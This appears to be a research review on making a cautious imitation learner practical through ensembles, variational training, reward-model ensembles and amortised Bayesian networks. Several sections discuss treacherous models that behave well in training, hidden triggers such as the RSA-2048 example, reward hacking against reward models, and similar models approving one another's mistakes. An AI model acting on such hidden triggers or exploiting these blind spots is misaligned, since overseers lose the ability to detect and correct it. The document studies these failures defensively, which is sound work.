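| 90% | 1.9 | 82% |

The last row is an extrapolation, since the latest copies in the experiment split off 62.5 percent of the way through training. Sharing is a poor trade-off at first, because sharing the first tenth of training saves only 9 percent of the compute and loses almost a third of the disagreement. Sharing does not reduce the compute per decision, which is still ten times that of a single model.

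Low-rank adapters (LoRA) take fewer resources to train and store than separate full networks. The developer freezes a finished network and trains a small correction to each large table of weights. Each correction is the product of two thin tables. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a correction of rank 16 has 131,072 numbers, or 0.8 percent as many. Ten adapters and the network they share therefore take up little more memory than the network alone, although each decision still needs about ten passes.

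In Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' experiments, pairs of adapters disagreed only a quarter to a half as much as fully trained copies that split off at the same point. Those copies disagreed about 70 percent less than separate models did, so the adapters kept perhaps 8 to 15 percent of the disagreement between separate models. Larger adapters disagreed more, but even very large ones disagreed less than half as much as the full copies. Other researchers have reported good diversity from adapters in classification, but they compared the adapters with copies of one pretrained network, not with fully separate networks.

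### Variational training at almost no extra cost

Variational training approximates the true posterior by fitting a simpler distribution to it. For years, this worked badly on large networks or required much more computation than ordinary training. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim et al., 2024) argues that a method called IVON has solved both problems.

IVON stores a mean and a standard deviation for every weight. At each training step, it draws one set of weights from this distribution, calculates the gradient at those weights and shifts the means. It derives the standard deviations from an estimate of the loss's curvature that it already uses to set the size of each step, so estimating the uncertainty adds almost no computation.

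The researchers trained a 773-million-weight version of GPT-2, an older language model, on about 50 billion tokens, or word fragments. IVON reached a perplexity of 12.6 in almost the same time as the standard method, AdamW, which reached 13.0. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a network trained with IVON was 77.5 percent accurate, compared with 75.2 percent for AdamW and 76.6 percent for plain gradient descent.

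Later papers report similar overhead. *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* (2026) puts it at about 1 percent, and *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (2025) finds almost none when training adapters with one sample per step. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) uses IVON in reinforcement learning, where drawing different weights makes a language model produce more varied answers. *SVRG and Beyond via Posterior Correction* (2025) adds a correction step that improves IVON's perplexity on a small GPT-2 model, but the extra computation cancels out any saving in training time.

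However, IVON isn't always stable. The audio paper warns that some of IVON's settings need careful choice. In *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026), IVON broke down on 14 of 20 runs with a network of 83 weights, even after an exhaustive search for good settings. I wouldn't give that failure rate much weight, because the paper promotes a rival method and a tiny network trained on 200 examples is very different from a language model. Still, the failures show that IVON's success at large scale doesn't make it safe to use without checking.

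The low compute requirement also applies only to training. To measure IVON's uncertainty on ImageNet, Shen and colleagues averaged the predictions from 64 sets of weights, which takes 64 passes per decision. Using only the mean weights takes one pass and is almost as accurate, at 77.3 percent, but it produces only one prediction, so there is no disagreement between predictions to measure. It also leaves a larger gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy, at 3.5 percentage points instead of 2.2.

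A more serious limitation is that all the samples come from one cloud around one solution. Izmailov and colleagues' compute-intensive samples appeared to lie in several separate regions, and they expect single-cloud methods to miss many good solutions. In the invoice example, "approve listed suppliers" and "approve anything under $5,000" might correspond to two distant sets of weights. A cloud around the first would contain many slight variations of the supplier rule, all of which would approve the $80,000 invoice.

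### Whether extra models pay for themselves

An ensemble's predictions are usually better than those of its members, so some of the extra compute improves performance. If an ensemble of ten networks performs as well as a single network ten times the size of each member, it might need no more compute than a standard system of equal ability, and the overhead factor would be close to 1.

Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four image classifiers with one wider network. Brier scores measure the error in predicted probabilities, and both scored 0.084, rising to 0.210 on a new set of similar images. Their improvements over a single small classifier were also mostly on the same images, with a correlation of 0.81. The researchers concluded that an ensemble offers nothing a suitable larger network can't, but they accepted that ensembles reliably improve performance and that a single network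 to match one isn't always easy to find. They chose networks with equal performance, so the comparison doesn't show which approach needs less compute.

*Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget* (2020) found that, when the memory budget is large enough, several thin networks together outperform one wide network that uses the same total memory.

The strongest result in favour of ensembles comes from language models with limited data. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, note that the computing power spent on training grows about fourfold each year while the supply of web text grows by 3 percent. They asked how best to use unlimited computation on only 200 million tokens. The usual approach, repeating the data and enlarging the network, eventually made predictions worse. A penalty on large weights up to 30 times stronger than normal fixed this. They then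 trained networks and ensembles of different sizes and projected the lowest loss that each approach could reach:

| Approach | Projected lowest loss |
|---|---|
| One ever-larger network, with the stronger penalty | 3.43 |
| Ever more networks of 300 million weights | 3.34 |
| The same, with settings chosen for large ensembles | 3.27 |
| Ever more networks of ever-larger size | 3.17 |

The difference between 3.43 and 3.17 means that the last approach would give the correct next token about 30 percent more probability, on a geometric average. These limits are extrapolations, but one comparison relies on them less because it uses an ensemble that was actually trained. That ensemble, made of three 300-million-weight networks, beat the projected limit for a single network of any size. If that projection is right, enlarging a single network would never match the ensemble, however much money was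 spent, so the ensemble's overhead factor would be below 1.

Kim and colleagues also found gains in a more practical setting. They further trained copies of Llama 3.2, a model with three billion weights, on four billion tokens of mathematical text. One copy averaged 35.8 percent on three mathematics tests, two together averaged 38.8 percent and eight averaged 40.6 percent, so the second copy brought most of the gain. A single copy trained by an earlier recipe on 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2 percent.

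Running the ensemble takes as much compute as running all its members. The researchers avoided this by training one small network to imitate an ensemble of eight. The small network kept 83 percent of the improvement, but it has no separate members whose predictions could differ.

When data is more plentiful, a single larger network has so far done better than an ensemble. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared single language models with ensembles of two or three. In the first comparison, the ensemble and the single model had the same total number of weights and the same data. In the second, they had equal training computation, which allowed the single model to use more data than each ensemble member. Most ensembles had a higher loss than the larger model in both comparisons, but the gap generally narrowed as the models grew.

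They explain this with a simple identity:

loss of the ensemble = average loss of its members − spread

An ensemble's spread measures how much its members disagree. The ensemble beats a larger model when its spread exceeds the larger model's improvement. Both quantities shrink as models grow, but the spread shrinks more slowly. In one family of models, a tenfold increase in size reduces the spread by about 30 percent and the error left after pooling the members by about 45 percent. If these trends continue, ensembles will beat larger models at some size. Researchers have already seen this on unusual data such as chess games and chemical formulas, where members disagree more. But they don't know exactly how much of the loss is unavoidable for any model, so the rate at which ensembles catch up is uncertain.

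These results are compatible with those of Kim and colleagues. A developer who has run out of useful data but can buy more computation has reason to consider an ensemble, while one with plenty of fresh data will probably do better with a larger network. Neither group has tested models anywhere near the size of today's leading systems.

The results also favour small ensembles. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the avoidable part of the loss fell roughly in proportion to one over the number of members. Ten members would therefore give 90 percent of the possible gain, and a hundred would add another 9 percent for ten times the compute. If the developer instead keeps the total size fixed, each member has to be smaller. By the scaling law for the same family of models in Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' study, a model a tenth the size has about 1.8 times as much avoidable loss, and one a hundredth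 the size about 3.1 times. So improved accuracy might justify two, three or perhaps ten hypotheses, but hardly the thousands that a small α could require.

It is less clear whether the extra members help a learner decide when to ask. Abe and colleagues found that their ensembles disagreed more on unfamiliar images, but only because the individual networks were less sure about them. When the networks' average uncertainty was the same, they disagreed about equally on familiar and unfamiliar images. In the larger public language models, however, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that disagreement was better than a single model's own uncertainty at identifying where a stronger reference model would make different predictions.

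These accuracy gains all come from averaging, whereas Cohen and colleagues' imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any leading model gives it. Suppose seven of eight networks give the clerk's approval a probability of 0.9 and the eighth gives it 0.3. The average is 0.825, so one poor network does little harm. Under the cautious rule, the learner approves with probability 0.3, refuses with probability 0.1 and asks with the remaining probability of 0.6. In Kim and colleagues' best large ensembles, each member overfitted the data more than a good single network would. Settings that make an ensemble more accurate could therefore make a cautious learner ask more questions.

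## Whether training finds the hypothesis that matters

The proof by Cohen and colleagues assumes a complete list of models of the demonstrator, including the true one. A developer has no such list, and training produces only one network at a time. A model that no training run finds can't affect any decision, however much weight the theory would give it.

### What the guarantee asks of training

The minimum rule can work without the true model, as long as some member of the top set gives the harmful action a low probability. For this reason, one commenter under *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* proposed sampling hypotheses from an approximate posterior. At least one sampled hypothesis has to be safe on each input, but it can be a different one each time.

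The true model's posterior seldom drops far, whereas even a good substitute can lose its weight quickly. Demski's example is a learner that imitates a woman called Sally. One harmless hypothesis happens to predict her views on flowers correctly, and one treacherous hypothesis correctly predicts her views on butter. If butter then unexpectedly becomes a large part of Sally's life, the harmless hypothesis can quickly lose weight to the treacherous one.

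Suppose the two hypotheses start with equal weight. The treacherous one gives 90 percent probability to each decision Sally makes about butter, and the harmless one gives 10 percent. Each decision then multiplies the treacherous hypothesis's relative weight by nine. After seven decisions, the harmless hypothesis has about a five-millionth of the treacherous one's weight, and it leaves the top set if α is one in a million. If every hypothesis still in the set is treacherous, their predictions can now agree on a harmful action.

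Cohen replied that some harmless hypothesis should also contain knowledge about butter, and some treacherous one knowledge about flowers, so only the overall balance between the two kinds matters. He granted that this assumes a brute-force search through all reasonable models. A search that uses less compute might miss the harmless hypothesis that contains knowledge about butter.

An exact model of Sally would remove the problem. But even Demski's very low estimate for a brain, 100 neurons with ten meaningful settings each, gives 10¹⁰⁰ candidates. Cohen called realizability realistic "in theory" but said he didn't think anyone could compute every hypothesis simpler than a human brain.

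### Hubinger's objection

Hubinger's argument in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* goes like this:

1. Gradient descent is a local search, and it returns the easiest model to find among those that do well in training.
2. Local search is far cheaper than a global search of the same space, at any budget.
3. Competitive developers will therefore use local search, which doesn't give them the N models with the highest posteriors.

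Gradient descent explores only the models close to its path, and it stops at one of them. Hubinger expected the space of networks to contain essentially every model a person could think of, but gradient descent never reaches most of them. Safety therefore depends on what makes a model easy for gradient descent to find.

He gave a simple reason why the easiest model might be treacherous. Take two planners that are identical except for their goals. If K is the length of the shortest description of something, then

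K(honest planner) − K(treacherous planner) ≈ K(honest goal) − K(treacherous goal)

The honest planner has to encode everything that people want from it, which may take many bits. The treacherous planner can have almost any goal, including a short one, because it will behave well during training whatever that goal is. If gradient descent favours simple models, it will favour the treacherous planner.

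This need not contradict Cohen's guess that the honest model is the shorter one, because Cohen had in mind an honest predictor that needs no goal of its own, while both of Hubinger's models are planners.

The evidence that local search takes little compute is gradient descent's track record. Hubinger pointed out in 2021 that gradient descent could already handle image classification, language modelling and complex video games on the budgets of the time, and its results have improved greatly since. Context trees are an exception, but they don't help with large networks.

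The last step matters most to a cautious learner. In Bayesian terms, Hubinger sees gradient descent as returning roughly the single model with the highest posterior, but the top set must also include the runners-up. He thought any local search would find it very difficult to draw N independent samples from among the best models.

Cohen suggested keeping the runners-up, since any good search has to consider many models before it selects one. Demski doubted that this would work for a neural network. The runners-up would be earlier versions of the same network, similar to the final one but worse, and they would often disagree with it merely because they were worse. He also cited research on "lottery tickets", small parts of a network that are present in its random starting weights and later account for most of its performance. If the final network contains a treacherous part, the earlier versions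 probably contain its beginnings. The experiments of Ravanbakhsh and colleagues support this view. When copies shared half of their training, their disagreement fell by 63 percent.

### Two replies

Kosoy replied that any effective learner has to approximate Bayesian reasoning, by which she meant that it can predict well from a reasonable amount of data on the problems that some rich prior covers. Besides restarting training from many random points, she suggested adding random noise to gradient descent and gradually reducing it (simulated annealing). Either method gives a population of networks whose agreement developers can check. She also mentioned neural network Gaussian processes, which treat a very wide network as a probability distribution over functions and so give a measure of confidence.

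Hubinger agreed that gradient descent must be doing something approximately Bayesian, but he didn't think it would therefore have the useful properties of Bayesian reasoning, such as limits on the number of errors. Restarts also sample models according to how often gradient descent reaches them, which may differ greatly from their posterior weights. If only one run in a million ends at an honest model, a hundred restarts will almost certainly miss it, even if a perfect Bayesian would give that model half the weight.

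Kosoy accepted that her methods have no formal guarantees. She regarded the lack of a theory of deep learning as a separate, broader problem on which researchers outside AI safety were already making progress. Hubinger sees most of the danger in that broader problem.

Cohen instead disputed the first premise. He doubted that a search that stops at the easiest model could produce human-level intelligence. Someone unsure what a friend means considers two readings and asks which is right, and a scientist thinks of several explanations and designs an experiment to tell them apart. Cohen therefore expected any generally intelligent predictor to use a messy search that proposes very different models, including any that a human could come up with. A predictor whose search missed plausible hypotheses would be less safe but also noticeably less intelligent, so its developer would have a commercial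 reason to improve it.

Hubinger answered that evolution isn't an intelligent predictor but produced intelligent predictors. Gradient descent might likewise find a network that can do science, even if gradient descent can't do science itself. Cohen thought training would have to be much more efficient than evolution, but he also described how a trained network might propose and compare many models of the world in a single pass.

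If intelligent networks do work that way, Cohen is right that they consider diverse hypotheses, but a cautious learner doesn't automatically benefit, because the minimum rule needs a separate prediction from each hypothesis and these hypotheses are hidden inside one network. Demski asked how anyone would check whether they agreed. Cohen said he had reduced the safety problem to the problem of extracting diverse models from a network, and he hoped experts on neural networks would take it up. He thought ten hours of failed attempts would be no reason to abandon it. Demski answered that people he knew had spent much longer on the approach before concluding it was fruitless.

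Hubinger first took the perfect Bayesian to stand for the trained network, so he said that Cohen assumed the whole problem away. He withdrew the objection when another commenter explained that the Bayesian stood for the training process, and he later said he was a lot more excited about the research. But he still considered Bayesian training unrealistic. Cohen agreed that neural networks are a much harder setting, because they have no error bounds.

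### When every model makes the same mistake

Even a large population of networks gives little protection if they all make the same mistakes. A commenter in the 2021 discussion pointed out that networks trained by the same method favour the same patterns. They may all rely on patterns that predict well in the data but mean nothing to a person, and none of them might resemble the demonstrator. The commenter still felt safer with several models than with one. Cohen conceded the objection, since he claimed a solution only for idealised reasoning. Hubinger cited evidence that large networks vary little between training runs, and even less as they grow.

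Even a small overlap in the models' errors makes a unanimous mistake much more likely. Suppose five models are each wrong on 1 percent of decisions, and the learner acts when all five agree. Since there are only two actions, models that are all wrong also agree. If their errors are independent, all five are wrong together with probability 0.01⁵, or once in 10¹⁰ decisions. If they share a tenth of their errors, they are wrong together with probability 0.1 × 0.01, or once in 1,000 decisions, which is ten million times as often.

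| Share of each model's errors common to all five | All five wrong together | Test decisions for a 95% chance of seeing it happen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10 billion | 30 billion |
| One in a million | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |
| One in a thousand | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| One in ten | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |

If the models share a tenth of their errors, the group fails a tenth as often as a single model, so the commenter was right to feel safer. But adding more models barely helps, because a hundred models with the same shared errors would also fail together once in 1,000 decisions. The five models would disagree on about 4 percent of decisions, roughly 40 times the query rate in the staffing example. The company would pay for answers to all those queries, and none of them would reveal the shared mistakes.

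The same reasoning weakens the case for repeating the training until it produces a safe model. The earlier estimate that 44 runs would almost certainly include a safe one assumed that the runs were independent. Demski thinks the uncertainty is mostly about the training method, so nearly all of it is shared across runs. If there is a 10 percent chance that the method always produces safe models and a 90 percent chance that it never does, the chance of getting at least one safe model is 10 percent, whether there are 44 runs or 44,000.

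### Reward models under pressure

Reward models of human preferences are a demanding test of shared errors. A language model trained to score highly on a reward model tends to drift towards responses that the reward model overrates, a problem known as reward hacking or overoptimisation. With an ensemble of reward models, a bad response scores well only if several of them overrate it, so training concentrates on the errors they share.

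*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used a reward model with seven billion weights as the measure of true quality. Five smaller reward models learned from its comparisons of pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. The five had the same pretraining and data, and differed only in their random seeds. A second version of the experiment reversed a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among human raters.

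They then generated up to 12,500 responses to each prompt and picked the one with the best score. When they scored each response by the lowest of its five ratings, which resembles the rule of Cohen and colleagues' imitator, true quality never declined as they searched more responses. Averaging the five ratings was less reliable, because quality eventually declined when some verdicts were reversed. The final responses from all the ensemble methods were up to about 30 percent better than those from a single reward model, or 75 percent better with the reversed verdicts.

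In reinforcement learning, taking the lowest rating reduced overoptimisation, but preventing it also required a small penalty on the language model for moving away from its starting point. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less encouraging conclusion using data from human annotators. They trained five language models from scratch, with different random seeds, at each of three sizes up to three billion weights. For each task, they then trained five reward models from each language model, again with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

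On ordinary test data, the 25 largest models differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point. But when two reward models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. Reward models with the same pretraining were much more likely to overrate the same responses, and making the models larger didn't remove this effect.

Ensembles of five reward models beat single reward models, and ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members shared pretraining. Neither kind eliminated reward hacking. Language models trained to write factual summaries made them too short, and those trained for summary quality made them too long. Assistants trained to be helpful overused formulaic answers. Every reward model in the ensemble had similar weaknesses, so no disagreement among them revealed the problem.

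The choice of labels may explain much of the difference between these results. Reversing verdicts at random doesn't push five models towards any particular mistake, but if human raters tend to prefer longer answers, every model that learns from them will probably pick up that preference. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that taking the lowest rating generally worked less well than taking the mean, the median or the mean with a penalty for disagreement. That is discouraging for a learner whose safety proof depends on a minimum.

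Much of the later work has tried to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three small output layers on one shared network and got about the same true quality as with three full reward models. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), other researchers found that low-rank adapters resist reward hacking better than separate output layers do. This fits the earlier finding that an ensemble works better when its members have less in common. Other groups average the weights of several reward models into one model. The resulting model can be more reliable on unfamiliar inputs, but it leaves no disagreement for a cautious learner to use.

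### Models from different companies

If different random seeds don't give enough variety, a developer could combine models from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how much such models differ by comparing 71 of them on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. So a learner that asked for help only when two such models disagreed would, on average, fail to ask about 60 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

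In a second set, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent expected from random choices. For two models of average accuracy, the researchers' regression implies a rate of about 54 percent if they share a developer and architecture, and about 40 percent if they share neither. Changing both the developer and the architecture therefore removes only about a third of the agreement above chance.

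Models from different companies can also make nearly identical errors. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

More accurate models had more similar errors, even when their developers and architectures differed. In the regression for the 71 models, the rate of agreement on errors rises from 60 to about 74 percent when two models from different companies are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. Some of this agreement may be harmless, because strong models mostly fail on questions with a very tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key, and agreement on those questions is weak evidence of how the models would behave elsewhere. But a cautious learner built from the best available models would start with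 less variety than one built from mediocre ones.

The researchers also simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of the applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been independent, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 percent. Many of those applicants were presumably a poor match for the job, so the rejections weren't all mistakes. Even so, the 20 rankings were clearly far less informative than 20 independent ones would have been.

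Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will, by chance alone, both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions. The basic form of their measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

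If the two models match on 91 percent of questions, their similarity is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. The full version also uses the models' probabilities and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. By this measure, the mistakes of leading language models became more similar as the models became more capable. Both studies date from the first half of 2025. If the trend has continued, today's much stronger models share even more of their mistakes.

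Similarity also matters when one model checks another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether answers from 39 models were correct. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge, even after controlling for accuracy. A group of similar models would therefore tend to approve one another's mistakes.

### Training models to disagree

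Ordinary training doesn't reward a network for differing from other networks, but a developer could add such a reward by training two networks to give the right answers on labelled examples and different answers on unlabelled ones. In the invoice example, the labelled examples are the clerk's 1,000 past decisions, and the unlabelled ones are new invoices. If the new invoices include large ones from listed suppliers, this training could push one network towards the supplier rule and the other towards the amount rule. One query to the clerk would then show which network was wrong. Kosoy's idea of training a second network to predict the opposite does something similar for one decision at a time.

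Disagreement is too easy to produce. With 100 unlabelled invoices, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations of approvals and refusals, and a large enough network could fit nearly any of them along with the old decisions. Most of these combinations would be absurd, and each network that predicted one would waste the clerk's time. The developer needs a way to reward only plausible disagreement, which again requires a good prior. Kosoy's comparison of the networks' training times or weight sizes might help, presumably because a far-fetched prediction should be harder to fit.

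The unlabelled examples also have to include the situations that matter. In CoinRun, pictures of levels where the coin is always at the far right would not be enough to separate "run right" from "get the coin", but pictures with the coin in unusual places might be, even if nobody had labelled the correct moves.

A treacherous model may misbehave only in a situation that the developer can't create. In Hubinger's example, a model behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. The developer doesn't know the factors, so no test or unlabelled example can include them.

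A cautious learner doesn't have to expose a model with a hidden trigger, because one honest network in the group is enough to block it. Training for disagreement therefore needs to produce only one network without the trigger. But the developer can't tell from the networks' behaviour whether it has, because a group in which every network has the trigger can behave exactly like an honest group on every example the developer can show it.

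## Training one network to stand in for many hypotheses

A developer who can't afford to run many hypotheses can instead train one network to give the answer that averaging over all of them would give. This is called amortised inference, because the developer pays for the averaging once, during training, and spreads the cost over every later decision. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, in the following way:

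1. Draw a hypothesis at random from the prior.
2. Use it to generate a small dataset.
3. Hide some of the answers and show the network the rest.
4. Adjust the weights so that the network gives the hidden answers more probability.
5. Repeat with a new hypothesis, up to millions of times.

Suppose each hypothesis is a coin with its own chance of heads, and every chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The developer simulates a million coins, tosses each one five times and hides the fifth toss. About 200,000 of the coins land heads exactly three times in the first four tosses, and for about 133,000 of those the fifth toss is also heads. The first four tosses contain nothing else that would help to predict the fifth, so the best prediction for all 200,000 is 4/6, or two-thirds. If the network predicts heads with probability q, its average loss on these coins is

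−(2/3) × ln q − (1/3) × ln(1 − q)

This is lowest when q is 2/3, at 0.637. Predicting 3/4, the share of heads so far, gives 0.654. Bayes' rule also gives 2/3, since with this prior the posterior average is (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2), or 4/6.

Müller and colleagues prove that the same holds for any prior. The posterior average has the lowest expected loss of any prediction, so a network that reaches the lowest possible loss must output it. The developer only needs to sample from the prior. Neither the developer nor the network has to list the hypotheses or calculate their weights.

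### Results on small tables

Müller and colleagues call these systems prior-data fitted networks. They first tested one on Gaussian processes, a family of random curves for which a formula gives the exact posterior average. The network's predictions and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones and stayed close for datasets of up to 2,000 examples. The researchers then made some properties of the curves unknown, so that no formula applied. The network came closer to the right answer than two standard approximations. It was over 200 times faster than one of them and 1,000 to 8,000 times faster than the other, a form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the compute-heavy method that Izmailov and colleagues used. These comparisons exclude the time spent training the network.

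The best-known network of this kind is TabPFN, which predicts missing entries in one column of a table. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) trained it on about 100 million artificial tables. Each came from a randomly drawn causal model, in which some quantities influence others through small neural networks, decision trees and other functions. The trained network takes a whole real table as input and predicts the missing entries without changing its weights.

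The researchers compared TabPFN with standard methods on 29 real classification datasets of up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. They scaled the scores so that the best method on each dataset got 1 and the worst got 0. With default settings, TabPFN averaged 0.939, and CatBoost, a leading method that combines many decision trees, averaged 0.752. Tuning raised the scores to 0.952 and 0.822. TabPFN also beat, in 2.8 seconds, an ensemble of the strongest standard methods that had been tuned for four hours.

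The overhead factor can therefore be well below 1 on small tables. Training TabPFN took two weeks on eight consumer graphics cards, or 2,688 card-hours. If a card-hour costs as much as an hour of tuning, the savings on tuning cover the cost of training after 672 tables.

Later versions accept much larger tables. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) lists the limits that the developers report:

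| Version | Most rows | Most columns |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 1,000 | 100 |
| TabPFNv2 | 10,000 | 500 |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 50,000 | 2,000 |
| TabPFN-3 | 1,000,000 | 200 |

The developers' own report, *TabPFN-3* (2026), claims that such networks have displaced decision-tree methods as the strongest predictors on standard small and medium-sized benchmarks. Results on medical data are more mixed. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 scored slightly higher than XGBoost, another tree method, on small datasets about diabetes, heart disease and breast cancer, but the differences were within the margins of error. XGBoost scored higher on two large collections of intensive-care records, by 0.819 to 0.792 and 0.792 to 0.759, and these differences were well outside the margins. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* reports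 the result in its title. The largest table in the list has only 200 million cells, whereas leading language models learn from trillions of words.

### From tables to random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) used random computer programs as a much broader prior. They aimed to approximate Solomonoff induction, which averages over every program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight. No computer can do this exactly, because there are infinitely many programs and some never stop. They therefore generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps and trained networks to predict the output one symbol at a time.

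They also trained networks on data from random context trees, for which the recursion described earlier gives the exact Bayesian answer. On sequences of 256 bits, the length used in training, the largest transformer matched that answer. On sequences of 1,024 bits, the transformers failed, although the LSTM, an older type of network, did better. A cautious learner that runs for years would have to process far longer histories than any in its training, so this failure is a bigger problem for it than for a network that reads one table at a time.

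Nobody can calculate the exact answer for the random programs. All the networks did better than a loose benchmark the researchers calculated from the programs. Transformers trained only on random programs also became slightly more accurate at unrelated tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they can't guarantee that their networks are as universal as the ideal.

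Some evidence suggests that the approximation gets worse as the number of hypotheses grows. In *Universal priors* (2026), a transformer stayed very close to the exact answer when the prior contained 2, 5 or 10 possibilities. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) found that a ten-layer transformer matched Bayesian predictions less closely as the researchers added components to the prior or dimensions to the data. A small α could require a cautious learner to consider thousands of hypotheses or more.

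The theory of universal prediction doesn't fill this gap. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites Sterkenburg's 2018 finding that no computable approximation can have any of Solomonoff induction's optimality properties. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) concludes that no learning method, Bayesian or otherwise, is truly universal. A trained network can at best be optimal for the limited prior its developer sampled from.

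### A small average error can hide a large one

A real network only comes close to the lowest possible loss. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) works out how much prediction error the remaining gap can add. Let η be the network's extra loss, in bits, compared with the exact posterior average. Averaged over worlds drawn from the training prior, the network's extra squared error is at most about 0.7 × η. In a particular world with prior weight w, however, it can be as large as η/w, up to a constant factor.

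Li and Teng's construction uses an opening sequence that always occurs in one rare world but has only a one-in-a-million chance of occurring under the prior as a whole. They take a perfect network and replace its next 10,000 predictions after that opening with coin tosses. Each replacement adds at most one bit of loss, but only in one run in a million, so the average loss rises by at most 0.01 bits. In the rare world, all 10,000 predictions are useless. If that world has a prior weight of one in a million, the exact average would have a total squared error of at most about 14 there, compared with at least 5,000 for the altered network.

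A hidden trigger, such as the factors of RSA-2048, is a rare opening of this kind, so a network can contain one and still have a nearly perfect average loss.

A developer who knows which rare worlds matter can compensate by drawing more of the training data from them. If 1 percent of the training data come from worlds that involve payment fraud, the extra error, averaged over those worlds, depends on η/0.01, however rare they were under the original prior. This doesn't help with a danger that nobody thought to include. Li and Teng's work is a preprint from October 2026. They drafted the proofs with AI tools and say they checked and revised all of them.

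### Recovering the disagreement

Even a perfect average of the hypotheses' predictions doesn't show whether they disagree, which a cautious learner needs to know to decide when to ask for help. Suppose the network gives the clerk a 50 percent chance of approving an invoice. Every hypothesis might agree that she approves half of all such invoices at random, or half of the hypotheses might be sure that she will approve this one and the other half sure that she won't. In the first case, Cohen and colleagues' imitator would approve with probability 0.5, refuse with probability 0.5 and never ask for help. In the second, it would always ask.

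A guardrail of the kind Bengio proposes can use the average directly, but the imitator needs to know how far apart the hypotheses are.

A developer can recover some of this information by asking for two predictions. In the coin example, after three heads in four tosses, the network should give the next toss a 4/6 chance of heads. If the developer then adds an imaginary head to the input, the prediction for the following toss should rise to 5/7. The variance of the hypotheses' predictions is

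P(heads twice) − P(heads)² = 4/6 × 5/7 − (4/6)² ≈ 0.032

After 3,999 heads in 5,998 tosses, the first prediction is still two-thirds, but the variance is only about 0.00004, because the remaining hypotheses nearly agree. For the clerk, the variance is 0 if we know she decides at random and 0.25 if the hypotheses are evenly split. The calculation takes only one extra pass through the network.

It works less well when the only dissenting hypothesis has very little weight. Suppose one hypothesis, with a weight of one in a million, is certain that the clerk will never make a particular payment, while all the others are certain that she will. The variance is about one in a million, so the network's predictions would have to be accurate to about one in a million. Li and Teng's result shows that a low average loss can't guarantee that accuracy for an unusual history. The minimum rule, by contrast,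 would give the payment a probability of zero as long as the dissenting hypothesis was in the top set.

### Sampling one explanation at a time

Another approach is to train a network to write out hypotheses instead of averaging them. Generative flow networks do this. Bengio cites early work that used them to infer the causal structure behind a dataset, and he hopes to use networks like these to generate theories.

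The score of a hypothesis is its prior weight multiplied by the probability that the hypothesis gives to the data. Each score is usually easy to calculate, but turning scores into posterior weights requires the total score of all hypotheses, which is infeasible to calculate. A generative flow network builds a hypothesis piece by piece, and training adjusts its choices until it produces each hypothesis with a probability proportional to its score.

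Suppose the network describes the clerk in two steps. It first chooses between the supplier and the amount, and if it chooses the amount, it then picks a limit. The scores and the correct probabilities are:

| Hypothesis | Score | Probability of the choices | Probability ÷ score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve listed suppliers | 8 | 8/9 | 1/9 |
| Approve anything under $5,000 | 0.75 | 1/9 × 3/4 = 1/12 | 1/9 |
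| Approve anything under $6,000 | 0.25 | 1/9 × 1/4 = 1/36 | 1/9 |

Training can compare the ratio in the last column across the hypotheses the network has tried and correct any differences. When the ratio is the same for every hypothesis, the network is sampling from the posterior. Ordinary reinforcement learning would instead push the network to write the supplier rule every time, because that rule has the highest score.

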